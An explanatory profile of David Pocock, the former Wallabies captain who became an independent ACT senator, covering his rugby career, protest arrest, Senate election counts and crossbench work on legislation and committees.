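# David Pocock: from Wallabies captain to independent Senator for the ACT

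## Who is David Pocock, and what came before politics?

David Pocock (born 1988) is an Australian politician and former rugby union player who has represented the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) in the federal Senate since 2022. He played 83 Tests (full international matches) for the Wallabies, Australia's national men's team, and captained the side in nine of them. The Senate is the upper house of the Australian Parliament, and a bill must pass both it and the House of Representatives to become law. Each of the six states elects twelve of the Senate's 76 members. The ACT, the small territory that contains Canberra, elects two, as does the Northern Territory. Territory senators are elected at every general election, roughly every three years, while state senators normally serve six years. Labor and the Liberals, the two big parties, won every ACT Senate seat from 1975, when the territory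 first gained senators, until 2022. Pocock sits as an independent on the crossbench, which is made up of members who are in neither the government nor the official opposition. A government without a Senate majority often needs their votes.

### Zimbabwe and Brisbane

Pocock grew up near Gweru in central Zimbabwe, on a 2,800-hectare farm where his family ran cattle and grew vegetables and flowers for export. He traces his environmental views to the farm. "Your early years shape you," he told The Owl UC in *David Pocock has spent a lifetime playing against the climate clock*, recalling how he watched birds and raised barn owl chicks with his father.

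In 2000 Robert Mugabe's government began seizing white-owned farms. Pocock's parents applied to move to Australia, and soon received a notice of compulsory acquisition that gave them 90 days to leave. The family spent eight months in Port Alfred, on the South African coast, until their Australian visas came through in 2002. They settled in Brisbane when Pocock was 14. At his new school he threw himself into sport and found "psychological comfort" in training, according to *David Wilmer Pocock*, a profile by Classic Wallabies, the organisation for former internationals. He put on 17 kilograms in the year before he joined the school's first team. When he announced the end of his Test career in 2019, he said that rugby had given him, as an immigrant, friends and somewhere to belong.

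### What an openside flanker does

A rugby union side has two flankers, who bind onto the edges of the scrum. The openside flanker, who usually wears number 7, takes the edge with more open field beside it and tries to be first to the next tackle. A tackled player has to let go of the ball, and an opponent who gets there quickly and stays on his feet may take it. If the tackled player hangs on, the referee awards a penalty. If he lets go, the opponent wins the ball, which players call a turnover. The chance lasts a second or two, because once players from both teams have closed over the ball they form a ruck, and nobody who arrives after that may use his hands. The flanker must therefore bend double over the ball while opponents try to knock him off it, often by the head and neck.

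Pocock was exceptionally good at this. In the quarter-final of the 2011 World Cup, Australia had only 24 per cent of possession but still beat South Africa 11–9. Pocock made 26 tackles and nine turnovers, according to the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2015). Classic Wallabies, which is not a neutral source, ranks his among the greatest individual performances in the World Cup's history. Earlier in the 2011 tournament he had withdrawn late from the match against Ireland with a sore back, and Australia lost 15–6. People who followed the team noticed his absence, though one match is weak evidence of how much difference he made.

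### The rise, and the captaincy of 2012

Pocock signed an apprentice contract with the Western Force, a new Perth club in the southern hemisphere's Super Rugby competition, for the club's first season in 2006. The coach, John Mitchell, picked him to play at 17, but the International Rugby Board, the sport's world governing body, enforced a minimum age of 18, so he debuted in the last match of the season, in Durban. He stayed for seven seasons and, according to Western Force's *Force Legends Series*, played 69 games.

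Pocock played his first Test in late 2008, coming off the bench to replace George Smith against New Zealand in Hong Kong. Within about a year he had taken over Smith's position. In 2010 he started all 15 of Australia's Tests and won the John Eales Medal, Australian rugby's top player award. He won it again in 2018 (Quekett, *Three-minute biography*). He was also a finalist for world player of the year in 2010 and 2011.

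Pocock first led the Wallabies in November 2011, when the selectors rested the regular captain, James Horwill, for a match against the Barbarians, an invitational side. That match did not count as a Test. The Test captaincy followed in June 2012. Horwill had injured a hamstring, and the coach, Robbie Deans, gave Pocock the job for one match against Scotland and three against Wales, as British & Irish Lions' *Deans names five new caps* (2012) reported at the time. Australia won all three against Wales. In August he led the side again, against New Zealand in Sydney, lost 27–19 and damaged the cartilage of his right knee badly enough to need surgery. That made five Tests as captain, and there would be no more for four years. (Several profiles give his age on becoming captain as 23. That fits the Barbarians match. By the Scotland Test he had turned 24.)

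His public campaigning had started by then. In 2012 he backed the Labor government's price on carbon emissions, which he thought was probably imperfect but a good start. Parliament later repealed it. He was also Western Australia's Young Australian of the Year in 2012. The award citation, which Quekett quotes, highlighted Eightytwenty Vision, a charity he had founded with his friend Luke O'Keefe to help poor people in rural Zimbabwe with maternal health, food and water. The charity voluntarily gave up its Australian registration in 2018.

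### Two lost seasons and an arrest

Pocock moved to the Brumbies, the Super Rugby club based in Canberra, for the 2013 season, which brought him to the territory he now represents. Knee injuries limited him to five games in his first two seasons. Early in the first, he tore the anterior cruciate ligament, one of the main stabilisers of the knee, in his left leg. Surgeons reconstructed the joint, but he ruptured the ligament again in 2014, in his third game back, and needed a second reconstruction.

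Pocock was still working his way back when, on Sunday 30 November 2014, he joined a blockade of the Maules Creek mine, which Whitehaven Coal was building in the Leard State Forest in northern New South Wales. He and a local farmer, Rick Laird, chained themselves to a digger and stayed there for more than ten hours, until police arrested them. BBC's *David Pocock* reports that about 30 people took part in the blockade, seven of whom had locked themselves to machinery. Pocock later described his own group as eight Canberrans, some of them public servants, and one farmer.

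The rugby authorities responded within a day. The Australian Rugby Union (ARU), as the national governing body was then called, issued a formal written warning. The ARU acknowledged that Pocock had personal views "on a range of matters" but expected him to put his duties as an athlete first. In a Brumbies statement, the club's chief executive, Doug Edwards, said Pocock had "clearly breached" the ARU's code of conduct and put the club in a difficult position. Neither body suspended him, and he was back at training on the Monday morning. SBS's *No regrets over protest* reported that Pocock turned down interviews and wrote on his blog that he had done the right thing. Years later he told The Owl UC that he had reached the point of being "willing to cop the backlash and consequences".

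Police first charged Pocock with three offences over the Maules Creek protest, including entering enclosed land without lawful excuse and hindering the working of mining equipment. At Gunnedah Local Court on 4 February 2015 he pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of hindering a workman in the use of property, and the prosecution withdrew the rest. The magistrate dismissed that charge without recording a conviction or imposing a penalty. Press reports differ slightly on the outcome. The headline of NBN News' *Former Wallaby cleared of protest charges* (2015) goes a little too far, since he had admitted the offence. Farmonline's *No penalty for Pocock's Maules Creek protest* quotes a court representative who wrongly described the result as a conviction with no penalty. The same representative said the court had used section 10(1)(a), which lets a magistrate find a person guilty and dismiss the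 charge without convicting.

The magistrate, Peter Miszalski, took into account Pocock's good character, the early plea and the absence of violence. Stephen Galilee, who ran the New South Wales Minerals Council, the state's mining lobby group, was unimpressed. He said nobody should be above the law, "whether you're a sportsman, a celebrity, a country music singer". Price, in *Galilee swipes at Pocock verdict*, reported his argument that the protest had put other people's safety at risk and that only heavier penalties would deter the next one. Galilee also said that nobody could stop the project any more, and he was right. Whatever its effect on public debate about coal, the protest had not visibly delayed Maules Creek, where construction was three months ahead of schedule and under budget. The first coal had left for export in December, and the state premier opened the mine in the week Price's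 article covered.

### The complaint of 2015

In March 2015, less than two months after the court case, Pocock repeatedly asked the referee, Craig Joubert, to watch for homophobic slurs during the Brumbies' 28–13 loss to the New South Wales Waratahs in Sydney. A Waratahs forward, Jacques Potgieter, had directed them at two Brumbies players. The ARU took up the matter the next day, fined Potgieter $20,000, half of it suspended, and sent him to awareness training. Potgieter apologised for what he called an "offhand remark", according to The Canberra Times' *Jacques Potgieter fined by ARU for homophobic remarks against Brumbies*. The chief executives of the ARU and the Waratahs both condemned the language.

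Within four months, the union had warned Pocock over one act of conscience and punished an opponent, Potgieter, because of another. It was applying its own rules in each case. Pocock's arrest at a coal mine fell under its code of conduct, which made no allowance for the cause, and Potgieter had broken the inclusion policy it adopted in August 2014.

Pundits and former players were more divided than the officials. Greg Martin, a former Wallaby turned commentator, told Brisbane radio that Pocock would suffer for it and would "never captain the Wallabies again". The Roar reported that Martin thought Pocock had done the right thing but predicted that it would split the playing group. Critics cited the old rule that what players say on the field stays there, and some called Pocock a "dobber", Australian slang for an informer. SBS's *Comment* described this reaction and rejected it. Clyde Rathbone,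 another former Wallaby, defended Pocock in The Canberra Times' *We need more David Pococks*, arguing that cameras and microphones had already ended the privacy of the field. He thought the fine was harsh and needed to be, and he expected Pocock to carry on even if it hurt his rugby.

After the match, Pocock linked the incident to marriage equality, saying that sport reflects society and that marriage equality "at some point is going to happen" (The Canberra Times, *David Pocock says no room for homophobic slurs in sport or society*). He and his partner, Emma Palandri, had held a ceremony in 2010 but refused to sign the legal documents while Australian law kept same-sex couples from marrying. He said he saw no logic "in excluding people from making loving commitments to each other", according to The Ethics Centre. Parliament changed the law in December 2017, and the couple signed their papers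 on 1 December 2018.

### The last Tests

Martin's prediction was wrong. Pocock captained Australia in four more Tests, always as a stand-in, which added to the five from 2012 for a total of nine. In November 2016 he led a 25–23 win in Paris and forced several turnovers, one of them late in the game. The coach, Michael Cheika, called his performance "inspirational" (Newman, 2016, *Pocock's performance was inspirational, says Cheika*). In September 2018 he led the team against Argentina because Michael Hooper, by then the regular captain, had a hamstring injury. The other two Tests were in 2019, against Samoa just before the World Cup and against Georgia during it.

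Hooper had become the regular number 7 while Pocock was recovering from his knee operations, so in 2015 Cheika fitted both into the team by moving Pocock to number 8, at the back of the scrum. With two specialists at winning the ball on the ground, Australia reached that year's World Cup final at Twickenham. Pocock scored a try, but New Zealand won. In an interview published in *David Pocock retires from rugby* (Doran, 2020), he said there was "probably some truth" in the idea that he might have stopped playing if Australia had won.

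Pocock signed in 2016 with the Panasonic Wild Knights in Japan, under an arrangement that kept him eligible for Australia, and took most of 2017 off, partly to study. He returned in 2018, started 11 Tests and won his second Eales Medal, but he missed the last match of that year with neck trouble and much of 2019 with a calf injury. His final Test was the World Cup quarter-final in Oita in October 2019, a 40–16 defeat by England.

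Pocock played 83 Tests for Australia, the figure Classic Wallabies gives, though published totals vary. Rugby Australia's *Wallabies team to play Georgia* (2019) lists him with 81 Tests before that match, and he then played two more, against Georgia and England. Some sources give 78, which was his total before the 2019 World Cup, where he played in all five of Australia's matches.

He played one more season in Japan and announced his retirement from all rugby on 23 October 2020, at 32. He told Doran that it was time, and that injury had not forced him out. He said he had "probably not" achieved what he wanted as a player, because he had never won a World Cup. He was finishing a master's degree in sustainable agriculture and hoped to help Zimbabwe qualify for the 2023 World Cup. Much of the rest of the interview was about politics. He named the climate emergency and the loss of species as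 the two biggest challenges people face, and called it "insane" that Australia was propping up gas when it could be building an economy on renewable energy. He also wanted a federal anti-corruption commission, to keep politicians "on their toes a bit more". He was still unsure what he would do next. He later organised the Cool Down, a climate campaign by Australian athletes, and in December 2021 announced that he would stand for the Senate.

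## How did Pocock win a Senate seat in 2022 and keep it in 2025?

### The athletes' letter

In August 2021, ten months after he retired from rugby, Pocock launched the Cool Down, an open letter from Australian athletes calling on Australia to at least halve its emissions by 2030 and reach net zero before 2050. More than 300 current and former athletes had signed by the launch, according to The Guardian's *David Pocock leads 300 high-profile Australian athletes in climate campaign* (2021). The Cool Down's *Protecting the future of the planet, the future of sport* describes matches lost to bushfire smoke and local clubs whose grounds had become unusable in drought. More than 470 athletes from over 40 sports eventually signed, including the cricketer Pat Cummins, the swimmer Cate Campbell, and James Horwill and Michael Hooper, the two Wallabies captains Pocock used to stand in for.

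The campaign came out of FrontRunners, an organisation that helps athletes and sports bodies act on climate change. Accounts differ on who founded it. David Pocock's *Bio* says he and his wife Emma founded it together in 2020, and that he "spearheaded" the Cool Down the next year. Bineth's *Emma Pocock is waking sport up to the impacts of climate change* credits her alone with starting it, and Sport New Zealand's *Aussie Frontrunner's climate action advice* calls her its founder and chief executive. She told Bineth that the letter's original target was 50 signatures. It seems fair to credit him with leading the letter in public and her with running the organisation behind it.

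### The group that went looking for a senator

By then a Canberra community group, proACT, had already asked Pocock to stand. Clare Doube, a human rights consultant, and her partner Glenn founded proACT in 2021. They modelled it on the "Voices for" groups, in which residents of an electorate discuss what they want from a representative and then back an independent. proACT talked to hundreds of people. They wanted a candidate with no party ties, a record on climate and a real chance of winning.

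proACT first approached Pocock in May 2021, according to the Canberra Times. The other contender for its endorsement was Kim Rubenstein, a professor of constitutional law, who announced her run in September. Both made their pitch and took questions in December, and proACT reported that its endorsement committee chose Pocock unanimously. He announced his candidacy on 17 December and gave his first interviews over Zoom from Zimbabwe, where he soon caught COVID and could not get home. Rubenstein stayed in the race with her own party, Kim for Canberra.

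Doube later became Pocock's running mate and, according to proACT's *Clare Doube to join Pocock ticket*, stepped away from the group until after the election. Before the 2025 election, proACT surveyed its supporters instead of holding a new contest, and endorsed him again. It reported "overwhelming support", as one would expect from people who had joined a group that helped elect him.

### A party named David Pocock

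Senate voters can number parties or groups above a line on the ballot paper or individual candidates below it. Only a registered party can have its name and logo above the line, and it must put up at least two candidates. In 2019, almost 80 per cent of ACT voters voted above the line. Without a named box there, Pocock would have had to ask most of them to change how they voted, so his supporters registered a party named after him.

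The campaign applied to register as a party on Christmas Eve 2021. The law requires a party to have 1,500 members who are on the electoral roll and not counted toward another party's registration. The campaign submitted 1,579 names, of which 1,565 passed the checks. Officials then tried to contact 55 of those members and stopped once 42 had confirmed their membership; none denied it.

Three members of the public lodged four objections, which the Australian Electoral Commission's *Notice of Party Registration Decision* summarises. They argued that one man's name cannot be a party, since a party is a group of people with a common cause, and that Pocock could not sit in the Senate because he was still a Zimbabwean citizen. The commission rejected both arguments because electoral law does not forbid naming a party after a person, and a candidate's eligibility does not affect whether a party qualifies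 for registration. The commission registered the party on 18 March 2022.

Pocock's citizenship was still a real problem, because section 44 of the Australian constitution bars foreign citizens from election to the federal parliament. He was a citizen of both South Africa, where he was born, and Zimbabwe, where he grew up. In April 2022 he announced that he had renounced both citizenships. "As any migrant knows, giving up citizenship is a huge thing," he said.

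### The money

The party declared almost $1.7 million in cash and in-kind donations from 768 donors. Just over half, $856,382, came from Climate 200, a fund set up by the investor Simon Holmes à Court that pools donations for independents who favour climate action. These figures, from David Pocock's 2023 statement *Campaign donations*, correct an early estimate in The Canberra Times, which had put the whole campaign at about $1 million and Climate 200's share at less than half.

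In his statement, Pocock emphasised his small donors and 2,200 volunteers, who staffed all 91 polling places in the territory. But most of the money came from very few people and organisations. The Canberra Times counted 12 large donors who gave a total of $1.4 million, including $224,000 from the financial trader Rob Keldoulis. Of the independents who won seats that year, only Allegra Spender and Monique Ryan, both in the House of Representatives, spent more than Pocock.

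Pocock's rule was to refuse donations from companies in fossil fuels, tobacco, junk food, property development and gambling. In 2023 the press reported that the investors behind Keep Them Honest, a company that had given him $50,000, held stakes in the fossil fuel industry, including an offshore drilling firm. The New South Wales Greens returned money from the same investors. According to The Canberra Times, Pocock kept his on the grounds that it had not come directly from a fossil fuel company or its representative. His decision was consistent with a narrow reading of his rule.

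### Beating Zed Seselja

Pocock's 2022 platform was climate action, social justice and integrity in politics. Bushnell (2021), in *Former Wallabies captain David Pocock punts on ACT Senate run*, lists a science-based energy policy, environmental protection and support for the Uluru Statement from the Heart, which called for an Indigenous voice to parliament. Pocock also promised to fight for territory rights. Federal law stopped the ACT from legalising voluntary assisted dying, which every state had done by polling day. He also pledged to hold quarterly town halls and publish his votes with reasons.

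Pocock targeted the Liberal seat. Zed Seselja, a conservative, had held it since 2013 in a city that leans left. He opposed territory rights and had abstained when parliament voted on marriage equality. Gary Humphries, the moderate Liberal whom Seselja had replaced, called this "a massive failure of political judgement" and thought Pocock could not have won without it. Humphries had his own reasons to say so, but his view is consistent with the fall in the Liberal share of the ACT Senate vote, from 32.4 per cent in 2019 to 24.8 per cent in 2022.

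Few people had expected that. Bushnell thought Seselja's base was solid and expected the progressive vote to split between Pocock, Rubenstein and the Greens. It did split, but under Australia's voting system that doesn't necessarily stop a progressive candidate from winning.

To win a seat, a candidate needs a quota, the smallest number of votes that only two candidates can reach when there are two seats. Officials divide the formal (valid) votes by three, drop any fraction and add one. In 2025 there were 293,474 formal votes:

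293,474 ÷ 3 = 97,824.67, which gives 97,824 + 1 = 97,825

The quota in 2025 was 97,825 votes. Three candidates could not all reach it, because they would need 293,475 votes between them, one more than voters cast. The same calculation gives a quota of 95,073 for 2022. If a candidate gets more than a quota, the surplus passes to those voters' next choices at a reduced value. If seats are still empty, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and each of those votes moves to the next choice marked on it. This repeats until both seats are full.

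In 2022 Pocock's ticket won 60,406 first preferences, or 21.2 per cent, against 70,739 for the Liberals. The decisive steps, from the Australian Electoral Commission's *Australian Capital Territory* (2022), were these:

| Stage of the count | Pocock | Seselja |
|---|---|---|
| First preferences for each man personally | 60,313 | 69,562 |
| After the United Australia Party dropped out | 65,800 | 75,410 |
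| After Rubenstein dropped out | 75,601 | 76,836 |
| After the Greens dropped out | 103,618 | 81,485 |

Nearly two thirds of Rubenstein's 15,144 votes went to Pocock, which brought him within 1,235 of Seselja. The Greens' candidate, Tjanara Goreng Goreng, was excluded next, and more than three quarters of her votes also went to Pocock. The Greens had recommended Rubenstein second, but she had already been excluded, so those ballots went to the next remaining candidate each voter had ranked.

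Labor's help mattered much less than it seemed to at the time. Labor had advised its voters to put Pocock second, and The Canberra Times' *Pocock's race to topple Zed in Senate gets significant boost* (2022) presented this as important news. But preferences are passed on only when a candidate has a surplus or is eliminated. Labor's Katy Gallagher finished 164 votes over the quota, and Pocock received 78 of them. In 2019 Labor had won more than 39 per cent of the vote and had a surplus of about 16,000 votes. By 2022 its share had fallen to 33.4 per cent, and many of the voters it lost had probably put Pocock first.

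### How independent?

Pocock's opponents attacked his claim to be independent in both campaigns. In 2022 the conservative group Advance Australia ran advertisements that portrayed him as a "Greens Superman". The advertisements broke electoral law, and Humphries thought they made Seselja look desperate. By 2025 opponents were calling Pocock a "fake independent" allied with Labor and the Greens.

The press gave the label "teal" to the independents who took wealthy city seats from the Liberals in 2022, most of them with Climate 200's support. James Paterson, the Liberal–National Coalition's campaign spokesman, said of Climate 200's candidates as a group that "they are Greens in Teal clothing". He did not name Pocock, who has never adopted the teal label. Pocock resembles the teals in his funding, his views on climate and the community group behind him, but he sits in the Senate, where his voters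 are spread across a whole territory and he needed Greens preferences to win.

Pocock responded to the charges in his *Election FAQs*, saying that he belonged to no alliance, made his own decisions and answered only to the people of the ACT. He recommended no other candidate on his 2025 how-to-vote card, which is at least some evidence of his independence. He had also stopped relying on Climate 200. The fund dates its support for him to 2021–2023, and during the 2025 campaign he said he had so far received nothing from it for that election. He said he aimed to raise all his campaign money from direct contributions. Some observers have guessed that he also wanted to shed the teal label, which is plausible, though he did not give that as a reason.

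Pocock was less convincing on donation disclosure. He had pushed for a law requiring candidates to reveal donations of $1,000 or more in real time, but the major parties had passed a weaker one that would start only at the following election. Asked why he did not list donations on his own website, he replied that the campaign would disclose those above $16,900 "in the usual way", although nothing prevented him from publishing the rest early.

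In May 2026, Pocock said on the ABC programme *Insiders* that he was open to the idea of a party of independents. Three teal members of the House rejected the idea the next day, according to The Nightly's *Former Australian Democrats leader Andrew Bartlett urges teal independents to avoid forming*.

### The 2025 result

For the second campaign, Pocock told supporters he would focus on the cost of living, housing, health, climate and nature. Climate, the lead issue of 2022, now ranked below household costs. He still used it to argue that he would be useful in the Senate. If the Liberal leader, Peter Dutton, formed a minority government, Pocock said he would be there "safeguarding" climate action, as Ward reported from the launch in *Independent Senator David Pocock makes minority government 'safeguard' pitch*. AI was again not among his listed priorities, although he had taken part in a Senate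 inquiry into it in 2024.

Pocock won easily in 2025. His ticket took 114,915 first preferences, or 39.16 per cent, which is 1.17 quotas, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *First preferences by Senate group* (2025). Some published tables still show 102,165 votes and a quota of 85,915, which come from an unfinished count. Labor won 31.7 per cent and the Liberals 17.8. Pocock's share rose by 18 points from 2022, while the Liberals lost seven points, the Greens two and a half and Labor less than two. Groups that stood in 2022 but not in 2025, including Rubenstein's, had won nearly 9 per cent of the vote between them. These net changes don't show which voters moved where, but disaffected Liberals alone could not have produced a rise that large.

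This time Gallagher, by now the finance minister, had to wait for preferences. Pocock won his seat on the first count with a surplus of 16,637 votes, most of which passed to his running mate, the climate campaigner Hannah Vardy. Gallagher was still about 2,000 votes short of a quota when Vardy was eliminated at the end of the count. Nearly half of Vardy's votes went to Gallagher and took her past the quota.

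## What has Pocock done in the Senate?

### When the government needs his vote

A bill passes the Senate if more senators vote for it than against it, and a tie counts as a defeat. When all 76 senators vote, the government needs 39. Labor, in office since May 2022, has never held that many seats. If the Coalition supports a bill, the crossbench makes no difference. If the Coalition opposes it, Labor turns to the Greens, and between them the two parties have had these numbers:

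| Date | Labor | Greens | Together | Compared with 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 26 | 12 | 38 | 1 short |
| February 2023, after Lidia Thorpe left the Greens | 26 | 11 | 37 | 2 short |
| July 2024, after Fatima Payman left Labor | 25 | 11 | 36 | 3 short |
| July 2025, after the election | 29 | 10 | 39 | just enough |
| May 2026, after Tammy Tyrrell joined Labor | 30 | 10 | 40 | 1 to spare |

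Pocock was in his strongest position at the start. Until February 2023 Labor and the Greens needed one more vote, and he was the chamber's only independent. Even then Labor had an alternative in the Jacqui Lambie Network, a Tasmanian party with two senators. Riotact, a Canberra news site, warned early in the term that the government would look to Lambie if it could not convince Pocock. After Thorpe left the Greens, Labor and the Greens needed two more votes, which Lambie's party could supply without him. So Labor needed Pocock only when the Coalition opposed a bill, the Greens backed it and enough of the other crossbenchers refused their support. Seat numbers alone are not enough to determine how often that happened. The number of independents also grew during the term, and Parliament of Australia's *Senate composition* lists six by March 2025.

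The 2025 election changed this. Labor and the Greens now hold a majority between them, according to *Landslide*, an ANU Press book on that election, and Parliament of Australia gives the same party numbers for 1 July 2025. Labor no longer needs Pocock for any bill the Greens support. If the Greens and the Coalition both oppose a bill, Labor needs almost everyone else on the crossbench, from One Nation to Thorpe, so Pocock's vote is far from enough. His vote is more likely to matter against the government. By late November 2026 the Coalition and the Greens had 36 votes between them and needed three more to carry a motion that Labor opposed, such as one to set up an inquiry.

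### The industrial relations deal of November 2022

Labor introduced its Secure Jobs, Better Pay bill in October 2022, when it was one vote short. The bill's main measure was multi-employer bargaining, which allows employees from different workplaces in the same industry to negotiate together. Labor expected this to raise wages, especially for women and the low-paid. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted the bill passed by the end of the parliamentary year, and The Squiz's *AusPol / 28 November 2022* (2022) reported that parliament would sit through to Saturday to ensure this. The deadline probably helped Pocock. According to the Goulburn Post, he agreed to supply the final vote in exchange for a long list of changes.

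David Pocock's *Wage rises that don't put small businesses at risk*, the statement announcing the deal, lists 15 government commitments, several of which limited the reach of the new bargaining rules. The bill let a union ask the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, to bring employers with common interests into a single negotiation. The deal exempted businesses with fewer than 20 employees and made the applicant prove the common interest for those with fewer than 50. It excluded civil construction from multi-employer bargaining. It also required at least nine months of bargaining, up from six, before the commission could declare a dispute intractable, and removed unions' power to stop a multi-employer agreement from going to a vote.

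Other commitments favoured workers. The minister gained the power to admit whole industries or occupations to the bargaining stream for low-paid workers, and firefighters gained easier access to compensation for seven more cancers. The government also promised to review the new law within two years. The Goulburn Post noted that none of the commitments was specific to the ACT.

Pocock called the result "a substantially different bill". He was describing changes he had negotiated himself, though the exemptions were real. He also credited members of the lower house and community advocates who had championed many of the reforms for years.

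### The building watchdog

The same bill abolished the Australian Building and Construction Commission (ABCC), which enforced workplace law in the building industry. Labor had long wanted to scrap it. In July 2022 Pocock opposed the government's move to defund the commission, but in November he voted to abolish it.

The Goulburn Post named the ABCC's abolition and multi-employer bargaining as controversial parts of the package. Coalition senators gave the abolition a section of their dissenting report on the bill, according to the contents list published by Parliament of Australia (2022). Pocock did not mention the ABCC in his statement on the deal. Two of his 15 commitments were about getting building contractors and subcontractors paid, but none of the 15 preserved any part of the watchdog. Because the abolition and the wage measures were in one bill, he could not simply vote for one and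 against the other. He could have made the ABCC's survival a condition of his support, but he bargained for other things.

### The Economic Inclusion Advisory Committee

One of those other things was a committee to advise on welfare payments. Pocock described it as key to his support and predicted it would be "a game changer for people living below the poverty line". Jenny Macklin, a former Labor minister, chairs the Economic Inclusion Advisory Committee, whose members are mainly economists, academics and community advocates. It began as an interim body in December 2022, and an Act of December 2023 made it permanent. According to the Department of Social Services' *Economic Inclusion Advisory Committee*, the committee must advise the government at least two weeks before every federal budget, taking account of the government's fiscal strategy. The government does not have to follow the advice.

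The government has mostly not adopted the committee's most expensive recommendation, a substantial rise in JobSeeker, the payment for unemployed people. In The Conversation's *Boosting JobSeeker is the most effective way to tackle poverty*, a committee member called this the most pressing of the 37 recommendations in the committee's first report, in 2023. That year's budget raised the payment, but the committee found the increase inadequate and put JobSeeker first again in 2024, according to David Pocock's *A safety net that keeps people safe*. It wanted the payment to reach 90 per cent of the age pension. Jervis-Bardy's *Treasurer Jim Chalmers urged to ‘substantially’ raise JobSeeker rate* reported that Labor, which was pursuing a second straight budget surplus, was likely to refuse.

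The Economic Inclusion Advisory Committee's fourth report, *2026 Report to Government* (2026), set out how to raise JobSeeker and related payments in stages. They would rise to 75 per cent of the age pension in the first year and then by five percentage points a year, reaching 90 per cent in the fourth. The Department of Social Services put the cost at $16.4 billion over the four years. By the end, 1.4 million people would be receiving an average of $202 more a fortnight. Modellers at the Australian National University expected the plan to lift nearly 320,000 people out of poverty by the fourth year. They estimated a higher cost of $19.4 billion, partly because they assumed that more people would qualify for parenting payments.

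The government did more on rent assistance, which it increased in 2023 and 2024. The committee found that the increases, together with higher base payments, had reduced housing stress. But rents then outpaced them. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the share of recipients spending 30 per cent or more of their income on rent rose from 39.3 to 42 per cent.

The committee says the government has fully carried out 6 of the committee's 40 earlier recommendations, partly carried out 23 and not advanced the other 11. (The first three reports contained 69 recommendations, so the committee presumably counted repeated ones once.) The figure of 23 looks generous, because it appears to include the call for a timetable for raising JobSeeker, which the committee has made in every report. Pocock secured regular, public and expert advice on poverty that has outlasted the deal that produced it, but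 he did not secure the JobSeeker increase that the experts keep recommending.

### Wins and defeats elsewhere

Pocock's first request to the Senate, in August 2022, was to bring an Auslan (Australian Sign Language) interpreter onto the floor for his first speech. Both major parties refused, fearing it would set a precedent, and the government offered to show the interpreter on screens instead.

His election promise on territory rights went better. In December 2022 parliament lifted the federal ban on territory laws for voluntary assisted dying, and the ACT passed its own law in 2024. Two Labor members of the House, not Pocock, introduced the bill that lifted the ban. Less than a year after the ban was lifted, he again defended the territory's right to make its own laws, against a Senate bill aimed at the ACT's drug laws.

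He had less success with a bill of his own to create a duty of care to young people. It would have required decision-makers to consider children's health and wellbeing before approving projects likely to add to climate change, such as new coal mines. A Senate committee recommended against the bill in 2024, Pocock wrote a dissenting report, and parliament had not passed it by the 2025 election.

When Labor and the Coalition agree, Pocock can do little except object. In November 2024 he and Lambie moved to send the government's electoral reform bills to a committee until March 2025, according to OpenAustralia's *Senator David Pocock*. The major parties passed the changes in February 2025.

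The same thing happened with the defence laws of November 2026. Issa and Remeikis (2026), in *Labor’s ‘heinous’ defence laws passed*, reported that Labor, the Coalition and One Nation voted for the bill in the Senate on 19 November, after the government cut the debate short. Pocock was one of only nine senators against it. The bill lets defence officials override state, territory and some federal laws. It also lets private contractors detain people, and anyone who photographs a defence zone could face up to seven years in prison, according to Remeikis (2026), in *Pocock warns Labor, Coalition of election reckoning over rushed defence bill*. Pocock called the bill "truly heinous" and moved the following week to delay it for proper scrutiny, but it still became law. By 4 December, The Point's *Draconian defence legislation rushed because government can’t prosecute an argument* (2026) had counted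 67 criminal offences in the new law. These accounts all come from outlets that opposed the bill, including The Point, which belongs to the Australia Institute, a progressive think tank.

### What a single senator can do in committee

Much of the Senate's detailed work happens in committees, where a senator doesn't need a majority to ask a question or publish an argument. The Senate has two standing committees in each main subject area: a legislation committee, which examines bills, and a references committee, which inquires into matters the Senate sends to it. Joint committees have members from both houses, and parliament sets up temporary select committees, each to inquire into one subject.

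David Pocock's *Committee Work* distinguishes voting members, who decide how a committee conducts its business, from participating members, who can attend hearings, ask questions and contribute to reports but have no vote on how the committee runs. In May 2026 Pocock's website said that he belonged to 21 of the 35 committees established that term. He was a voting member of only four. Sixteen of the other 17 were the legislation and references committees in all eight subject areas, so the total is a better measure of his access than of his workload.

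That access is useful at Senate estimates, the regular hearings where senators question ministers and officials about spending and administration. Legislation committees run these hearings, but other senators can also attend and ask questions. A defence committee's record from early 2026, published by the Parliament of Australia, lists Pocock as attending, although he was not a full member. Officials' answers go on the public record, so estimates is one of the few places where an independent can get information without first winning a vote.

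When a committee reports, a senator can attach additional comments, which add to the majority's findings, or a dissenting report, which disagrees with them. Pocock's website lists 25 sets of additional comments and six dissenting reports. The second list is incomplete, since David Pocock's *Media Releases* mentions another dissent from May 2024 on the tax on offshore gas. Even so, he has mostly asked for changes rather than rejected a report. On the bill to make the Economic Inclusion Advisory Committee permanent, for example, he wanted a guaranteed place for a person with disability and a rule that the treasurer and the social services minister attend at least one meeting a year. He also wanted limits on the minister's power to dismiss members, according to David Pocock's *Transparency needed for poverty committee to have maximum impact*. His last recommendation was to pass the bill with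 those amendments.

A participating member of a committee can do little when the voting members refuse to look into something. In October 2026 the rural affairs references committee decided not to hold a public hearing in its inquiry into paraquat, a weedkiller. Pocock took the matter to the full Senate, arguing in a motion that the decision had shut out the pesticides regulator and scientific and medical experts. The motion appears in OpenAustralia's *David Pocock, former Senator* (the title is wrong, as he is still in office). The site also lists him as having spoken in 191 debates in a year, well above the average for a senator, with a note that such numbers do not measure quality.

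The Australian Parliament's list of committee members confirms Pocock's four voting roles, but it gives only surnames, so his roles could be confused with those of Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator who sits on several other committees. The Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation Committee checks the regulations that ministers make under existing laws. The Selection of Bills Committee recommends which bills should go to an inquiry. The Joint Committee on the National Capital and External Territories deals with federal responsibilities in Canberra, among other places, and is the closest of the four to his constituents' interests. The fourth was a temporary committee on the integrity of information about climate change and energy. Parliament added a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026, according to Webb, Newcomb and colleagues in *From patchwork to playbook* (2026),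 and Pocock also sits on it.

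## How did AI become part of Pocock's agenda, and what does Pocock propose?

### The 2024 inquiry

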